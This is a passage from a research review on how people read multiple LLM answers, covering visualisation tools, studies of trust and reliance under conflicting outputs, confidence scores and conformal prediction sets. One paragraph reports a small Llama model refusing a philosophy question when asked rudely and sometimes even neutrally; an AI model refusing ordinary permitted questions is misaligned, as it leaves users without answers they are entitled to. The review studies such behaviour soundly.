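A merged graph can suggest sentences that the model never wrote. Suppose one answer is "Elara was a botanist from Wales" and another is "Edmund was a pilot from Kent". The graph merges the shared words "was a" and "from", so a reader can also follow its links to form "Elara was a pilot from Wales". With two names, two jobs and two places, the graph contains eight sentences, but the model wrote only two of them.

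GROVE prevents this by drawing each answer as a continuous line through its words in order. Elara's line goes through "botanist" and "Wales", and no line joins Elara to "pilot". This works well if the reader can follow a line through a crowded word. But lines are coloured by prompt, so 20 answers to one prompt all have the same colour. Selecting an answer in the list highlights its line, so the reader can check a sentence more reliably than by tracing it by eye.

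A graph that merges near-synonyms could also hide small differences between adjectives, which mattered to the lawyer in Gero and colleagues' study.

### Three tests of the graph against a list

Reif and colleagues ran three online experiments in which participants acted as game designers working on prompts for fantasy monsters and places. Each participant used both the graph and a plain list, with different texts in each.

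In the first experiment, people saw two sets of answers to the same prompt and chose the more diverse one, completing as many comparisons as they could in three minutes. In the second, they answered questions about a single set of 20 answers, such as which name appeared most often or which sentence was in the set. In the third, they saw 20 answers from each of two hidden prompts and judged, for example, which prompt's answers mentioned a creature more often or which prompt had produced a given sentence.

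| Task | Participants | Included in the accuracy analysis | Accuracy with graph minus accuracy with list (0 to 1 scale) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more diverse set | 47 | 36 | +0.12 | 0.03 to 0.21 |
| Understand one set | 44 | 26 | −0.057 | −0.098 to −0.015 |
| Find differences between two sets | 40 | 40 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |

All three differences were statistically significant. With the graph, people were about 11 seconds faster per comparison in the first experiment and about a minute slower in each of the other two, but none of these time differences was significant.

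The analysis excluded 11 of the 47 participants in the first experiment and 18 of the 44 (41%) in the second because they ran out of time on one of the interfaces. This is a serious weakness in the second experiment. The remaining participants may have been faster readers, and the result could be different for slower ones. The third experiment excluded nobody, so its result in favour of the list is more reliable.

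The first experiment counted the higher-temperature set as the more diverse one, although the two temperatures differed by only 0.1. With a limited number of answers, chance alone could make the lower-temperature set more varied. Temperature can also change wording without changing content. When Reif and colleagues asked a model to name a Greek god or goddess at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, it consistently answered Zeus, in slightly different words.

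Random errors in the answer key would not by themselves favour the graph. But temperature directly affects word choice, and GROVE displays words. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the graph helps people see variation in wording, but weaker evidence that it would help them notice when ten differently worded stories have the same plot. To test this, researchers could ask people to rate the variety of plots in each set and use those ratings as the answer key.

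The graph's poor results on questions about frequency are surprising because it makes common words larger. In the third experiment, participants did better with the list when judging how often names appeared, matching phrases and estimating percentages. This may be because a name can appear in several places in the graph when its position in the sentence varies. Participants also called the graph "visually dense" and "hard to follow".

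In all three experiments, people preferred the graph for understanding the range of answers, although in two of them they answered more accurately with the list.

The texts were short descriptions with similar structures, which suits the graph. The graph also works well for alternative translations, whose wording tends to diverge and then match again. When Reif and colleagues asked for stories about Seattle at a temperature of 1, the graph was unreadable and showed only that the stories differed. More answers can make the graph even harder to read, because each one needs its own line.

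### Summarising choices instead of words

Longer answers need larger units. *Evalet* (2025) presents a tool that extracts fragments from many answers and compares what each fragment does. Alnouri, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Fingerprints for LLM Generation Comparison*, published in May, describe each answer by three kinds of choice:

- Content is the topics of the sentences, which the program finds with BERTopic.
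- Expression is the style of the answer. The program measures grammatical features, such as the present tense, and uses a statistical method called factor analysis to combine features that tend to occur together.
- Structure is the use of formatting such as headings and lists, which the program counts.

The program draws a separate heatmap for each kind of choice. Each column is one answer, each row is one choice, and a stronger colour means the choice is more prominent. Answers from different prompts or models appear in side-by-side blocks that share the same rows, so a reader can see which choices are typical of each block. Clicking a cell opens the text with the relevant sentences highlighted.

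Alnouri and colleagues applied the method to four examples, mostly based on earlier studies. In one, they asked a small Llama model the same philosophy question politely, neutrally and rudely, collecting 100 answers for each version. The rude prompt consistently led to refusals, which fits earlier findings that impolite prompts often give poor results. The neutral prompt also led to some refusals, which they hadn't expected. In another example, they told GPT-3.5 to answer a question about telescopes as an African person or a physically disabled person. The heatmaps showed stereotyped topics such as a lack of access to scientific equipment, and refusals appeared as nearly empty columns.

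These examples show that the heatmaps can reveal known patterns in long or varied answers, where GROVE's graph would work poorly. But the designers read the heatmaps themselves, and for most examples they knew what earlier researchers had found. They didn't test whether other people could find the patterns or would see false ones. The evidence about users is therefore stronger for GROVE, though some of it is unfavourable.

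The topics are also machine-learning outputs and can vary. Compton's 1,140 runs of BERTopic showed how much its topics depend on the settings, so another run could give the heatmap different rows. Alnouri and colleagues note that topics can become too narrow and noisy as the number of answers grows. A language model also writes the labels for topics and styles, and a misleading label could affect how someone reads an entire row.

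### Which questions need the original text?

In the experiments with GROVE, people were better at judging how often a name appeared when they used the list of answers than when they used the summary, even though this is a question about the whole set. The results therefore don't quite support a simple rule of using summaries for questions about the whole set and the text for questions about single answers.

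A summary should keep the information needed to answer the reader's question. GROVE's graph shows where wordings split and rejoin, which helps people judge how varied the answers are. For counting names, a bar chart would probably work better than either the graph or the list. Reif and colleagues similarly note that when a model picks random numbers, a histogram is often clearer than their graph. A heatmap of topics can show that 40 of 50 answers discuss a promotion, but not how many advise taking it.

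Every summary also requires someone to decide in advance what matters. The researcher with the stories about Joe and Fido wouldn't have known to count names before reading some stories and noticing that the names repeated. Raw text is slow to compare, but it lets readers find differences that the designer didn't plan for. Readers also need the raw text to check exact wording, as the lawyer did.

Writing one good answer is a different task from judging a model. *LLMartini* (2025) presents a tool that sends a request to several models, merges similar answers and shows conflicting ones for comparison. In a study with 18 people, the tool worked significantly better than copying answers between browser tabs. Keeping conflicting answers separate is sensible because merging them could hide a disagreement that the user needs to resolve.

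In the GROVE experiments, 80% of participants liked the idea of combining the graph with the list, and the full tool already does this. A user could find an unusual branch in the graph and then read the answers that follow it. But the experiments tested each view separately, and readers often ignore details they have to ask for. Nobody has yet measured whether people who start with the graph then read enough text to correct a mistaken first impression.

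## Does seeing several conflicting answers change trust and understanding?

People's opinions of a model can differ from what they do with it, just as their liking for GROVE's graph didn't always match their accuracy with it, so it helps to separate trust, reliance and comprehension. Trust is an attitude towards a system, which researchers usually measure with ratings. Reliance is what people do, such as changing their own answer to match the model's. Comprehension is what they learn from the text. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users question chatbots' answers in real conversations, also separates trust from reliance. It cites warnings that people's dependence on a system doesn't prove the system deserves their trust.

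Someone who distrusts a chatbot may still copy its answer because they have no time to look elsewhere. Trust can also stay high when answers vary. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people who used ChatGPT reported more trust than people who used Google, even though ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent.

Less trust is an improvement only if people trusted the model too much before, and trust ratings alone can't show whether they did. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw answers one at a time and gave the same trust ratings to those with unfaithful explanations as to those with genuine ones.

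### Does disagreement lower trust?

Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, measured all three outcomes with 252 people in the United States and Britain. When asked which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, GPT-3.5 sometimes gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and sometimes Germany. The researchers took one passage with each answer, edited them to give parallel details, and made two paraphrases of each.

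Participants first answered from their own knowledge. They then read one, two or three passages, answered three comprehension questions and rated the AI's capacity from 1 to 7. The passages were all correct, all wrong or in conflict. Counting the different orders, the study had 14 versions, with 18 people in each.

Conflicting passages slightly lowered the capacity rating, by 0.16 standard deviations (β = −0.16, 95% interval −0.23 to −0.09). The regression controlled for how many passages were correct, whether the first one was correct, and people's prior knowledge. Most people who commented on a conflict thought it showed that the AI didn't understand the information, but some still found its reasoning sound.

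Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, found no such change, but their study was much smaller. The 19 participants, most of them graduate students, each looked at GPT-4's answers to one of four questions. They all saw a single answer, ten answers, and another ten with matching sentences highlighted by Positional Diction Clustering. After each display, they rated their workload, trust and how human-like the model seemed.

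None of these ratings differed significantly between the three displays. With only 19 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, so this isn't good evidence that the number of answers makes no difference. Some follow-up comparisons between the four questions were significant, but they involved only four or five people per question, and Swoopes and colleagues warn that these comparisons may be faulty.

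The interviews suggest that average trust might also stay the same because people drew opposite conclusions from the extra answers. Several used them for cross-checking and took agreement as a sign of reliability. One person who kept getting the same main answer about the density of Jupiter and Saturn said, "I wouldn't even check Google." Another, who saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle, decided that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". But a third person, who had asked who invented the light bulb, thought the differing answers showed that the model was knowledgeable. One participant trusted ten answers about work-life balance more than a single answer because they always included some advice the participant approved of.

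### Do people follow conflicting answers less?

Lee and colleagues measured reliance with the switch fraction, which is the proportion of people who ended up with the AI's answer among those whose first answer differed from it. When three passages conflicted, the answer that two of them gave counted as the AI's answer. The table combines the published counts for the different versions.

| | Switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one | Switched from the correct answer to the AI's wrong one |
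|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three passages, two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

People relied heavily on consistent text. As the right-hand column shows, 18 of the 19 people who started with the correct answer gave it up after reading only wrong passages. A single dissenting passage made people more likely to keep their own answer, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign of more critical reading. But switching fell by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. People relied on the AI less without becoming noticeably better at telling when to rely on it, although the groups are too small to rule out a modest difference.

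Some participants said that when they noticed a conflict, they chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, or that fitted what they already knew. Fluency is a poor guide here because the wrong passages came from the same model and had the same structure as the correct ones.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied agreement and dissent on a larger scale. In their main experiment, 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For each one, they answered on their own, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then gave a final answer. The advisers were decision trees from a Rashomon set, all exactly 70% accurate on the test cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

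The next table shows what people did when three advisers' majority contradicted their first answer.

| Prediction | Changed to the majority's correct answer: unanimous / split | Kept own correct answer against a wrong majority: unanimous / split |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% / 46% | 21% / 60% |
| Whether a defendant reoffends | 54% / 31% | 42% / 75% |
| Whether someone wants a second date | 59% / 37% | 32% / 65% |

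One dissenter again made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

People's final answers were more accurate with three advisers than with one on the income task (about 74% against 71%) and the dating task (68% against 64%), but not significantly so on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. When five advisers split three to two, people's final answers were not significantly more accurate than their first answers, and their confidence fell on two of the three tasks. Some participants said disagreement confused them.

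### Do readers understand more?

In the Nobel Prize experiment, average comprehension was similar whether the passages agreed or conflicted. After regression adjustments, conflict raised comprehension scores by 0.13 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.20). In separate analyses, conflict raised scores with two passages (0.11) but had no significant effect with three. Lee and colleagues suggest that conflict makes people read more carefully, but that a third passage adds so much reading that they start to skim. One participant said the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information".

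The study's design weakens this conclusion because the comprehension scores partly reflect whether people had received the right information. Two of the three questions concerned points on which the British and German passages differed, and people scored higher when more of their passages were correct.

With two passages, a conflict always means that exactly one is correct, so the regression can't cleanly separate the benefit of noticing a conflict from the benefit of having one correct passage instead of none. The two effects are easier to separate with three passages, because the majority in a conflict can be right or wrong. The gain with three passages was not significant.

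The third question asked about a detail that was the same in every passage. It is the fairest test of whether conflict makes people read more carefully, and conflict had no significant effect on it. (The question may have been too easy to reveal a difference.)

Lee and colleagues also resampled their data to simulate models that are right between 50% and 98% of the time. Two passages helped comprehension at every accuracy level, and three generally harmed it. The researchers recommend showing one answer when a model is right more than 90% of the time and two when it is less accurate. But the simulation reuses the same readers and question, so it can't show whether this advice holds for other subjects.

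The passages were also tidier than most repeated answers. They came from a 2023 model, were no longer than 180 words, and differed mainly in the country they named. Participants couldn't search for more information or ask a follow-up question. Later papers sometimes leave out such limits. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), for example, summarises the study as finding that conflicting outputs increase comprehension, but doesn't mention that the gain depended on the number of passages.

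### Do conflicts help people find errors?

Comparing answers could be especially useful to people who can't check the original. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested this with 15 blind and low-vision people who already used AI to describe images. The paper cites earlier work as showing that multiple responses reduce trust. That claim is stronger than the evidence on text answers supports. Lee and colleagues found a small fall in perceived capacity, and Swoopes and colleagues found no significant change.

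Each participant examined nine images, three in each of three formats. One format was a single description, and another was a list of nine, three each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The third combined all nine into one text that included the alternatives within its sentences, such as "a marble or glass or wood top", and added a summary of what the models agreed on, what they disagreed on and what only one of them mentioned. Participants had up to four minutes per image to point out claims that seemed wrong, speculative or a matter of opinion.

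| | One description | List of nine | Combined text and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Wrong or speculative claims correctly flagged, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| False alarms, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Rated reliability, 1 to 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

People flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the combined text as with a single description. A smaller share of the factual claims they flagged were false alarms (13 of 104, against 5 of 23 with one description), so they were still flagging selectively. The number of flagged claims did not differ significantly between the combined text and the list, but 11 of the 15 people liked the combined text best. A screen reader reads text in sequence, so users of the list had to remember each description while listening to the next.

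The 4.9-fold increase overstates how much better people became at detecting errors. Nine descriptions contain more claims than one and probably more mistakes, and Chen and colleagues did not report what share of those mistakes people found. They also told participants to look for unreliable claims, which someone choosing an outfit might not do. The images they chose were difficult, such as blurred photographs and complicated charts, so lower ratings were reasonable. The study can't show whether ratings would stay high when the descriptions are accurate.

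With the combined text, people flagged 118 claims, 112 of them because of inconsistencies. With only one description, they had to use weaker clues, such as missing detail or hedged wording. One participant considered a chart description very reliable because it contained no "perhaps", although that description was among those with the most factual errors.

Inconsistency can also mislead people, because a description of a complex map may leave out a country without denying that it is there. One participant flagged a correct statement about Romania because only some of the models had mentioned it. An interface should therefore distinguish contradictions from omissions, as the summary in this study did.

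A single answer can also contradict itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions with prepared AI answers. One wrong answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half.

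People agreed with wrong answers in 83.3% of responses when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. The contradictions seem to have helped people reject wrong answers, though most responses still accepted the wrong answer. Agreement was about 73% when wrong answers came with no explanation, so a contradiction may do little more than cancel the explanation's persuasive effect.

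This comparison is weaker than the rest of the experiment because the researchers didn't assign contradictions at random. Contradictions happened to occur in 3 of the 12 wrong explanations, and those three questions may have differed in other ways. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) interprets the results as showing that people notice consistency more readily than correctness. It also describes a newer experiment that varied both consistency and correctness and found what it calls nuanced effects.

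### When agreement misleads

Repeated answers, like repeated clusterings, can agree because they share a mistake. Suppose a model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a user asks each question twice. The mistakes could be random and independent, or the model could get the same questions wrong every time.

| Two answers to the same question | Random slips | Repeated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
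| Both right | 81% | 90% |
| One right, one wrong | 18% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that an answer is right if both agree | 99% | 90% |

The model is equally accurate in both columns. When its mistakes are random, agreement between answers is strong evidence that they are correct, and conflict exposes most of the mistakes. When it repeats the same mistakes, a second answer reassures the user but adds no evidence. Real models make both kinds of mistake, and users can't tell from the answers which kind is more common.

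A logic puzzle in Swoopes and colleagues' study shows how following the majority answer can mislead users. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest child in her family, while Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs, so the person with an elder brother must be Clarissa. In the paper's example, eight of GPT-4's ten answers began by naming Keira.

If a model gives the wrong answer to a question 80% of the time, three attempts produce a wrong majority 90% of the time and ten attempts do so 97% of the time. Asking more often makes the mistake look more certain. Lowering the temperature can have a similar effect, because it makes the answers more alike without adding information.

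Some people gain confidence when a model repeats its answer. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and then try again with follow-up prompts. Confidence rose in 19 of 47 cases, but people changed their answer in only three. One reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of uninformative agreement. They asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 had judged each car from its photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. Half the participants saw only the combined verdict, and the other half saw all three. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two partial verdicts agreed.

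| | Saw combined verdict only | Saw all three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Partial verdicts agree: followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Partial verdicts agree: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Partial verdicts conflict: followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Partial verdicts conflict: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People followed the AI more when they saw the partial verdicts agree, including when it was wrong, but seeing the verdicts conflict had almost no effect. In the Nobel Prize experiment, conflict did reduce reliance. The results may differ because the car buyers still had a combined verdict to follow.

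Ignoring the conflicts did no harm because the study was designed so that they didn't predict errors. Participants couldn't have known that, because they never learned which verdicts were right. Mishra and colleagues can't tell whether people noticed the conflicts and dismissed them or never looked. The figures for wrong advice come from only eight cars where the partial verdicts agreed and eight where they conflicted.

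The experiment also shows why more correct decisions don't always mean better judgement. Even the best-performing group was right only 66.9% of the time, less often than if they had accepted all of the model's verdicts. A display that makes people follow a fairly accurate model more often will raise their scores, even if it makes them worse at spotting the model's mistakes.

Agreement between different models is usually better evidence, because their errors are less likely to coincide. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time. Tsuchiya and Baba's decision trees were trained on the same 500 cases, so their errors were not fully independent, but unanimous panels were still highly accurate, and participants who followed them were often making a sensible choice. People in the car study who followed agreement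 did much the same thing, but in that study agreement was uninformative.

Someone looking at a screen can't easily tell whether the answers came from one model or several, so an interface could help by stating this. When three models agree, naming them as well as reporting "9 of 9 answers agree" gives the reader more information than the count alone.

Evidence from outside the models helps even more. When two models disagreed about whether a medicine bottle was square or round, one participant in the image study pointed out that holding the bottle would settle it. For factual questions, a link to a source can serve the same purpose. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding sources to answers that had no explanations reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with correct ones from 67% to 73%. Sources therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones,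 which a dissenting answer did not clearly do in the experiments on switching. However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link.

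## Do displays of model uncertainty lead to better decisions?

An interface can warn people about a possible mistake without showing them several answers. It can show a confidence score beside one answer, give a range instead of a single number, list every plausible label, or highlight doubtful words. These warnings are useful only if they help people make better decisions.

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Calibrated scores make this easier, but people still have to act on them sensibly.

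### One hundred decisions

Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions with help from a model that is right 70 times (the numbers are invented):

| | No uncertainty display | Display that only makes the person warier | Best possible use of calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right, person follows it | 66 | 60 | 60 |
| Model right, person departs from it | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Model wrong, person follows it | 26 | 20 | 15 |
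| Model wrong, person departs from it | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 70 | 75 |

The wary person follows the model 80 times instead of 92 and would probably report trusting it less. They reject six more wrong answers but also six more correct ones, so accuracy stays at 70. A study that counted only accepted wrong answers would show an improvement, from 26 to 20.

The last column assumes that the model gives 90% confidence on 50 questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 50% confidence on another 50, of which it gets 25 right. It also assumes that the person alone would be right 60% of the time in both halves, whether or not the model is right. The best strategy is to follow the model when its confidence is 90% and ignore it when its confidence is 50%, which gives 45 + 30 = 75 correct decisions. Even with this strategy, the person answers wrongly on ten questions that the model got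 right.

A fair test of an uncertainty display needs three baselines. The person alone would get 60 right, and with only that baseline, the wary person's display would appear to add ten points that came entirely from the model's answers. The model alone would get 70, so the wary person adds nothing to it. The person with the model's answers but no uncertainty display also gets 70, and only this comparison isolates the display's effect.

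A rational-user benchmark adds an upper limit, which is the average score of an imaginary user who knows how likely each outcome is, given the information on the screen, and always takes the best action. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) points out that nobody restricted to the same information can do better on average. Subtracting the best possible score without the display from this limit gives the value of the display's information, here 75 − 70 = 5 points. If real users scored 72, they would achieve two-fifths of the possible gain.

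*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) applies the same reasoning to teams of a person and a model. It finds the most that combining the two could add by comparing the rational user's score with that of the person or the model alone, whichever is better.

Even a perfect user's decisions can improve only a little with a chart. For one experiment, *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) calculates that such a user would average 1.77 million simulated dollars with any of the charts tested and 1.57 million without one. All the charts contained the same information, so if real users did better with one than with another, the difference came from how they read them.

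### Confidence scores

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when confidence scores are wrong. They asked 126 people to identify cities in photographs from three options. People gave a first answer, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence differed between three groups of 42.

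| AI's average confidence | How often people adopted its advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches its accuracy) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Confidence scores influenced people, and inaccurate scores reduced the benefit by almost half. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one noticed that the scores were inaccurate.

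In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or about right, and gave them feedback on their answers during the practice phase. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions from the overconfident AI but also rejected more correct ones, so their results did not improve significantly.

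Everyone in these experiments saw a confidence score, so the results show that good scores are better than bad ones, but not whether they are better than no score at all. Li and colleagues also defined calibration by averages, so a model that gave every answer a confidence of 70% and was right 70% of the time would count as well calibrated, even though its scores wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to doubt.

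Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked whether people benefit from an explanation of why a model is uncertain. They gave 208 people eight claims to check, including one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as went into building it. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict and its certainty as a percentage, based on two documents that participants could open. One group saw only the verdict, the percentage and the documents. Another also saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw what had raised or lowered the model's certainty. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

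People used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, so they could tell correct verdicts from wrong ones fairly well. The explanations did not significantly change this. People used 52% of the verdicts when they saw an explanation of the uncertainty, 58% when they saw reasons for the verdict, and 54% when they saw only the percentage.

The explanations may have added little to what participants learned from the documents, since 64% of them opened both documents for every claim. Some people also found the uncertainty explanations contradictory. The explanation for the windmill claim listed the words "never generate" as evidence supporting the claim, although they came from a sentence denying that a professor had said this.

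The percentage itself also influenced people, who used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. But Warren and colleagues had deliberately balanced the set of claims so that high-certainty verdicts were right no more often than low-certainty ones. Paying attention to the percentage therefore couldn't have improved anyone's decisions, though participants had no way of knowing this.

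In this experiment too, every group saw a percentage. Sun's PhD thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes the same experiment as a chapter, so the thesis doesn't provide separate confirmation.

Models can also express doubt in words. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's overreliance on a model. But appropriate reliance also requires accepting correct answers, and people who become warier may reject more of those too.

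### Ranges

Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, tested ranges with 51 gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliver food for platforms such as Uber. A tool recommended when to work and estimated how much the driver would earn. It had four versions:

- The basic version gave average earnings for the week and for each hour.
- The daily version gave an average for each day instead of the week.
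- The range version added a pessimistic and an optimistic figure, taken from the 10th and 90th percentiles of earnings.
- The hedged version had the same ranges but described what "a driver following this schedule" earns on average, instead of what "you" will earn.

Ranges increased drivers' trust, although the researchers had expected them to reduce it by making the possible error visible. Drivers' trust and their willingness to plan with the tool also depended on how accurate they thought the estimates were. Daily estimates and hedged wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low.

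One possible reason is that a range is less likely than a single estimate to turn out wrong. A driver who earns $430 after seeing an estimate of $500 may feel misled, but $430 would fall inside a range of $400 to $600. If future earnings vary as past ones did, they should fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of past earnings 80% of the time. A wider range would capture earnings more often, but a range of $100 to $1,000 would do little to help a driver choose when to work.

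The study was about trust and reliance, so it doesn't show that drivers who saw ranges earned more. The bus experiment with quantile dotplots is better evidence about decisions because it scored people's choices.

### How conformal prediction builds a set

When a model chooses among labels instead of estimating a number, it can give a set of plausible labels, called a prediction set. Conformal prediction is a method for building sets that contain the correct label at least as often as the user specifies, for example 90% of the time. It works with any model that scores the possible labels:

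1. Collect n examples with known labels that the model did not see in training.
2. Give each example an error score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct label. A confident correct answer gets a score near 0.
3. Sort the scores from low to high. If α is the acceptable error rate, take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new item, include every label whose score (1 minus its probability) is below the threshold.

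With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability above 15%. If the model gives "bottle" 92% for a clear photograph, the set contains only "bottle". If it gives "bottle" 40%, "candle" 35% and "bucket" 17% for a blurred photograph, the set contains all three.

If the new item comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined list, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In that case, the set contains the correct label. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce large sets.

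The guarantee holds on average across all items, so sets for one group of people or one type of image may miss the correct label more often. The guarantee can also fail when new items differ from the examples.

People also can't use the guarantee to choose among the options in a set. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) calls the best use of a set "underdefined". A doctor who sees "flu" and "pneumonia" in a set can't tell whether the model gave them equal probabilities or made one five times as likely as the other.

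### Trials of prediction sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 450 people on three tasks. People named objects in photographs that appeared for 0.22 seconds, identified emotions in online comments, or classified names in sentences. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels every time, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the three-label lists and the conformal sets so that both contained the correct label about equally often.

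| Task | Conformal set compared with no help | Conformal set compared with three labels | Accuracy of the model alone | Did people with conformal sets beat the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | +0.8 standard deviations | +0.5 | 83% | Yes |
| Emotions | +1.0 | +0.4 | 67% | No |
| Names | +1.0 | +0.7 | 91% | No |

On the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. All of the improvements in accuracy were statistically significant, but conformal sets did not consistently make people faster.

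Sets that varied in size worked better than fixed sets of three labels, but the improvement was greatest when the conformal set contained a single label. In those cases, people shown the fixed sets had to pick that same label out of three. The gain may therefore come less from people responding well to uncertainty than from their seeing a single answer when the model was confident. A group that saw only the model's top answer would have helped to separate these effects.

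In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Most of the images were distorted, for example by blur or artificial snow. People were right 41% of the time without predictions, 63% with the model's top answer, 64% with its top ten and 66% with a conformal set. Seeing the model's top answer therefore improved accuracy far more than adding a display of its uncertainty did.

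The averages hide opposite effects. On easy distorted images, people were right about 90% of the time with the top answer, 86% with the top ten and 80% with a set. Sets did better on hard distorted images:

| Hard distorted images | No predictions | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sets (30 labels on average): people's accuracy | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Smaller sets: images for which the display included the correct label | None shown | 0% | 60% | 90% |
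| Larger sets (91 labels on average): people's accuracy | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |
| Larger sets: images for which the display included the correct label | None shown | 10% | 20% | 90% |

People were less accurate on these images with the top answer than with no help, because it was nearly always wrong and some people followed it. They did better with the sets, partly because the sets contained the correct label far more often. The sets could have missed more correct labels, and so might have helped less, because the distorted images differed from those used to set the threshold. When the sets averaged 91 labels, people did no better with them than on their own.

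Participants didn't seem to recognise which display helped them most. The sets increased their earnings the most, but when asked what they would pay to use the display they had used again, participants offered an average of $1.70 for the top answer, $1.84 for the top ten and $1.78 for the sets.

Both trials used classifiers that are several years old, and current models would probably label many of these images and comments more accurately. The trials are still useful evidence of how people respond to sets, but their accuracy figures reflect those older classifiers.

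*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports a later trial that examined who benefits from prediction sets. The 600 participants guessed occupations from photographs or short biographies, or emotions from recorded speech. The sets mostly helped, but not equally. For biographies, they raised the odds of a correct answer by 46% when the subject was a woman and 63% when the subject was a man.

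A common remedy is to adjust the sets so that they contain the correct label equally often for each group. This widened the gap in all three tasks, although some differences within single groups were not statistically significant. For biographies, the odds then rose by 91% for women and 44% for men. The gap widens because the program can include the correct label more often for a harder group only by adding labels to that group's sets, and longer sets help people less. Cresswell and colleagues recommend giving groups sets of similar size instead.

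### Taking options away

Some systems require people to choose a label from the model's prediction set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports 194,407 answers from 2,751 people about 1,200 images, and finds that people were right more often when the set was smaller. According to Zhang and colleagues, research on such systems suggests that people decide more accurately when they can't choose a label outside the set, as long as the model is well calibrated.

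The drawback is that people can't give the correct answer if the set leaves it out, even when they know it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) addresses this harm, where the system causes an error that the person wouldn't have made alone.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to a series of decisions. In the study's game, 1,600 people fought a wildfire by choosing which burning square of a map to deal with next. An AI scored each square, and the program faded out those that scored too far below the best one. A setting controlled how large a gap was allowed. At one extreme, players could choose any burning square, and at the other they had only the AI's choice.

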